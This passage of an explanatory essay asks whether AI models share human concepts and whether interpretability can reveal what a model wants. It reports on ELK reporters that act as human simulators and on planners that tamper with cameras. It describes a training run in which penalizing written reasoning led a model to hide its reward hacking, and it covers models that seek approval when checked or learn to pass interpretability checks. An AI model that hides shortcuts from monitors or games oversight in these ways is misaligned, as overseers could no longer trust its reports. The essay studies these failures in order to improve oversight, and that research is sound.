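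The link could also arise because developers train most vision models to be useful to people, and many models learn from categories that people chose. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their collection of models. The link with IT and human choices remained after they accounted for how strongly each model grouped images by category, so shared categories alone don't explain it. However, all the images showed everyday objects, on which models and people are most likely to agree.

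Mahner and colleagues also found no sign that scale produces universality. Universality had a correlation of 0.08 with the number of parameters and −0.04 with ImageNet accuracy, and neither was significant. This seems to conflict with Huh and colleagues' finding that more competent vision models are more alike. Both findings could be correct, because the studies measured competence differently, and Huh and colleagues compared neighbors while Mahner and colleagues compared dimensions. Evidently, whether larger models converge depends on what one measures.

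Even if scale did lead models to represent reality more accurately, their representations might not end up human-like, because human representations also reflect human senses and needs. Koepke and colleagues borrow the word *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it for the perceptual world of each species. A tick, for example, perceives differences in heat, and a bat perceives echoes. A model could become more human-like as it learned what people know, and then less so as it learned things they don't.

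Natural abstractions would reduce this problem. Temperature remains useful to someone who knows a lot about molecules, so a more capable learner should keep such summaries while adding new ones. People would still recognize part of what the model represents, but that part could be a shrinking share of the whole.

### Whether shared dimensions are readable

Mahner and colleagues also asked people to label 1,059 of the dimensions. For each one, raters looked at the 64 photos with the highest values and said whether the photos had a concept in common, a similar appearance, both or neither. Raters found nothing in common in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. This is good evidence that the features vision models share are also the ones people find easiest to name.

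This doesn't show that people can read most of a model. The model-specific dimensions, which raters often could not interpret, contributed just as much to the similarities. The test also used only the highest values, which can make a dimension look more uniform than it is, as with VGG-16's "animal" dimension.

Models can also share features that few people would think to look for, such as the circular representations of numbers that GPT-J, Pythia and Llama use for addition. Other shared features might have no simple description, since agreement between models only shows that the same structure is useful in both.

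Philosophers raise a further objection about what a representation refers to. Suppose a feature is active for dogs and also for foxes seen at dusk. It could represent "dog", in which case its response to the foxes is an error, or "dog or fox at dusk", in which case both responses are correct. Deciding between these readings is known as the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measures behind the Platonic hypothesis can't solve it, because they only capture which activity goes with which inputs. Two models could match perfectly on this feature, and a person who labeled it "dog" would still misread both. The paper suggests a more active, task-based analysis, which would fit with the causal interventions in earlier sections.

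Natural abstractions might narrow the choice of labels, because "dog" is a much more useful summary than "dog or fox at dusk". But Wentworth and Lorell's result guarantees only that a good enough summary contains the information, not that a single neuron or direction encodes it. Even if every capable model had the human concept of a tree, researchers would still have to find where each model represents it and how later layers use it.

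## What the gap means for checking what an AI system wants

People who worry about advanced AI care more about what a model wants than about its concept of a tree, and good behavior in tests can't settle what it wants. Training on human data seems to offer a way around this problem. The argument that it does has four steps, and each step after the first needs something that the previous one doesn't provide.

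| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Models trained on human data behave like people | The likeness has to hold in situations nobody has tested |
| They do so by using human concepts | Human concepts have to be the easiest way for training to produce the behavior |
| People can find those concepts inside the models | Tools have to catch weak and rare features, and labels have to hold on new inputs |
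| People can therefore read the models' aims | People have to distinguish what a model wants from what it only knows about |

A model that continues a revenge story well probably represents revenge, but this doesn't mean that it seeks revenge.

If each of the argument's four steps had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 41 percent chance of holding. But people might be able to read a model's aims even if one of the steps fails. The circles Llama uses to add numbers are readable even though hardly anyone adds that way, so human-like concepts would help people read a model's aims but may not be necessary.

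### Predicting people without thinking like them

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues against inferring human concepts from human-like behavior. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, which can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's writer can pick 101 and 103 and write down their product, 10,403. A model that reads from left to right sees 10,403 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after doing the experiment, but the model has to predict the results without doing the experiment.

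Yudkowsky sees the same asymmetry in human mistakes, since an actress who knows someone well enough can work out and perform the errors that person would make without being equally prone to error herself. Models also have to predict quickly what people wrote slowly, such as a rap battle that took someone an hour to write. Because predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human, Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do.

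The examples show that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, but it is less clear that they show how models think. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that being human has no upper limit of difficulty either, and that a conclusion that models think differently should depend on whether their task is different, not on whether it is harder. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related objection in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that at the level where a language model is a next-token predictor, a person is also a predictor of what the senses will register next. Since people still have concepts and aims, we can learn little from the label "predictor" about what goes on inside.

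Defenders of the hopeful argument add that a model has limited capacity and must use it efficiently. Many human errors are systematic because they come from a rule of thumb, and following the same rule is often the simplest way to predict them. Predicting random slips would take a great deal of capacity for little gain. Human text also contains a lot of worked reasoning, and a model that learns to continue it may learn to take the steps itself, reaching correct conclusions for the same reasons people do. On this view, the model also learns concepts of fairness and harm from the data, because it is hard to predict an argument about a broken promise without some grasp of why people object to breaking one.

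Both sides have some support. In a single pass through its layers, Llama adds by a method that schools do not teach, as Yudkowsky might expect, but a model that writes out its working can follow human steps one at a time. The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that many learners might share the concept of a tree because it depends mostly on the world, but betrayal depends on how human minds work. Representing betrayal is useful to a model trained on human text, while it may be much less useful to a system trained only by rewards for finishing tasks. As one commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, developers now also train models on synthetic data and human ratings, so an argument about text prediction alone covers less and less of what shapes a model.

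Even if the defenders are right about concepts, they have not shown that models share human values. To predict an argument about a promise, a model must represent what people care about, but it doesn't have to care about those things itself.

### Concepts beyond human ability

A model might start with human concepts and outgrow them. Chris Olah has a conjecture about this. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic program for understanding networks' internals. Evan Hubinger described the conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long discussions with Olah, but cautioned that the account was an interpretation.

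Very simple models are easy to read. In a linear regression, for example, each coefficient shows how much one input matters. Olah thinks somewhat larger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. With more capacity the concepts become clearer, and Olah found InceptionV1 easier to read than AlexNet, an older and weaker network. Olah expects this trend to continue until models reach roughly human ability, after which their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien.

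The evidence for the rise is mixed, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that scale did not make vision models' units easier to interpret. The predicted fall is harder to test because it concerns systems that surpass people. Hubinger suspects that the fall reflects the limits of unaided human readers and that people with AI assistance could still interpret these systems. They would then need to know that the assistant was explaining the model truthfully.

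Chess is a useful test because programs have played it better than any person for decades. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations. So, at least in a game with fixed rules, a network can learn human-like concepts without human data and still have them when it plays far better than people.

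*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. The researchers first compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from its own games with its activity on as many from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activity spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The difference of about 5 percent suggests there is something new to find, but this count gives a tiny variation as much weight as a major concept.

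AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and compared the continuation that the search favored with inferior ones. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activity that satisfied

v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺(t) is the activity after t steps of the favored continuation and z⁻(t) the activity after t steps of an inferior one. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. It represents something that the favored plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

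Most of these candidates never reached a human player. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating it, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because activity from human games could account for those concepts about as well as activity from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates remained.

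Four of the world's best players then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles before trying new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers did not tell the players what the concepts were, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

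| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. But the counts above imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts, so the gain is less certain than the published figure suggests. The study also had no comparison group of players who studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may partly have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, and regard the result as a proof of concept.

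In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened the Black king's position enough for White to sacrifice a queen (worth nine points by the usual count) for a bishop and a knight (worth six together). The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's continuations, and two of four afterwards.

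However, a few experts may be able to learn a concept from examples even though nobody can yet describe it. Schut and colleagues found it difficult to label the concepts without oversimplifying them, and they accept that it may not be clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

The ingredients of AlphaZero's plans were often familiar. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in its priorities. It gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. It has no reason to win quickly or avoid complicated positions, whereas people have limited time and energy. In a causal test reported in the same version, strengthening a concept's direction helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme. But people had already labeled these themes, so the test doesn't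 show that AlphaZero uses the newly discovered concepts.

These results are some evidence that readability does not drop suddenly once a system surpasses human ability. They don't show how quickly readability declines, because the researchers selected concepts for being teachable, and the pupils were among the best players alive. They also don't test whether people can discover a system's aims, because the players already knew that AlphaZero's training rewarded winning and were only learning how it wins.

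### What is true and what people would believe

Even finding out what a model knows is an open problem, and it should be easier than finding out what the model wants. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show after various actions. A planning program uses these predictions to choose actions whose results look good. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever has happened. The model may represent the tampering, because it has to predict what the cameras will show, but people who see only the predicted images will not know about it.

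The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a vault that protects a diamond, controlled by an AI model and monitored by a camera. To find out what the model knows, developers train a second component, called the reporter, to answer questions from the model's internal activity. They train it on questions whose answers people are sure of. At least two very different reporters would do perfectly in training. A truthful reporter translates what the model represents about the diamond into an answer. A human simulator uses the same activity to predict what the camera will show, then gives the answer that a person watching would believe.

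| What happens | Camera picture | Truthful reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief puts a photograph in front of the camera and takes the diamond | Diamond | "Gone" | "Safe" |

The reporters will give the same answers no matter how many cases like the top two rows the developers use. They differ in the bottom row, where people most need the truth but cannot supply it. Mistakes in the training answers make training favor the human simulator. If a photograph fools people in one case out of 1,000, the human simulator matches all 1,000 of their answers, while the truthful reporter matches only 999.

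Even if developers staged some thefts and labeled them correctly, a reporter could simulate what the developers believe, and it would then give the wrong answer whenever a trick fooled them.

Whether the model's representations are human-like matters here. Suppose developers favor the simplest reporter that fits the answers. If the model represents diamonds roughly as people do, translation is simple and developers have a good chance of getting the truthful reporter. If the model represents the vault in some unfamiliar way, translation may be more complicated than simulating a person looking at a picture, in which case developers would get the human simulator.

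The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses several proposed solutions and why they might fail. One is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Suppose a person watching the video thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a closed box contains a coin. A reporter that gives the person's best guess will always answer "no", while a truthful one will answer "yes" in about 30 percent of such cases. But a reporter could use the model's internal activity as a source of random numbers and answer "yes" 30 percent of the time, whether or not there is a coin. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this trick will also be simpler than translating.

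Such counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it usually would. Real training might well favor translation, especially for familiar objects. Still, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 is already a small example of the problem. The explanation matched what a person would say, but not what researchers found inside the model.

### Written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. But this reasoning is also an output, so training can change it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that penalized reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut the developers did not intend. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

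Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a finding that mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

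If the 26 percent reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, while the number it mentioned in its reasoning fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who only read the reasoning would have thought the problem was getting smaller. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

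### What would count as evidence about aims

The same thing could happen to evidence from inside a model. Hubinger's account of Olah's views includes the idea of using interpretability tools during training to reward a model for reaching its answers in the right way. It also includes a warning that the model may learn to pass the tools' checks without reaching its answers that way. Researchers should therefore keep at least some tests out of training.

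A test of what a model wants is useful when different aims would lead to different results. Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activity that tracks whether people are checking its work. This finding alone reveals little about the model's aims, because a model can represent this without acting on it. But the researchers can also weaken the activity along this direction without changing the text the model reads, which might separate two aims that ordinary tests can't. A model that aims to help should stay about as helpful as before, while one that aims for approval when people are checking should become less helpful.

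This test could still mislead. A large change to a model's activity might make its answers worse just by disrupting it, so researchers should compare its effect with that of equally large changes in random directions. If the change has no effect, they may have changed the wrong direction. The direction's label could also be wrong, in the same way as a reporter's answers. A direction that seems to stand for "the user is better off" may stand for "the user will believe they are better off". To tell which it is, researchers need cases where the user is mistaken and the researchers know the truth.

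People checking what an AI system wants also need to know how often their methods succeed. Hubinger describes an "auditing game" from Olah's team at OpenAI, in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher tries to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Researchers could play the same game with hidden aims. Suppose auditors find a hidden aim in 18 of 20 altered models but also report hidden aims in 5 of 20 unaltered models. If one model in ten has a hidden aim, a positive report raises the probability that a given model has one from 10 to about 29 percent, and a negative report lowers it to about 1.5 percent.

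These invented figures would apply to a new model only if its aims were as easy to find as the planted ones. Aims that develop gradually in training could be more spread out. Hubinger notes that auditing works best when the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools, but a model with aims to hide may be trying to.

An aim may also have no feature of its own, just as Dennett's chess program had no rule for getting its queen out early. If so, failing to find a feature for seeking approval would be only weak evidence that a model doesn't seek approval. Researchers could instead compare the plans a model chooses with those it rejects and look for what the chosen ones have in common, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's continuations. They suggest their methods could form a framework for finding concepts in other systems, but have tried them only on AlphaZero. AlphaZero's search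 lists the alternatives it considered, but a language model usually leaves no such list, so researchers would first have to work out which other plans the model had represented.
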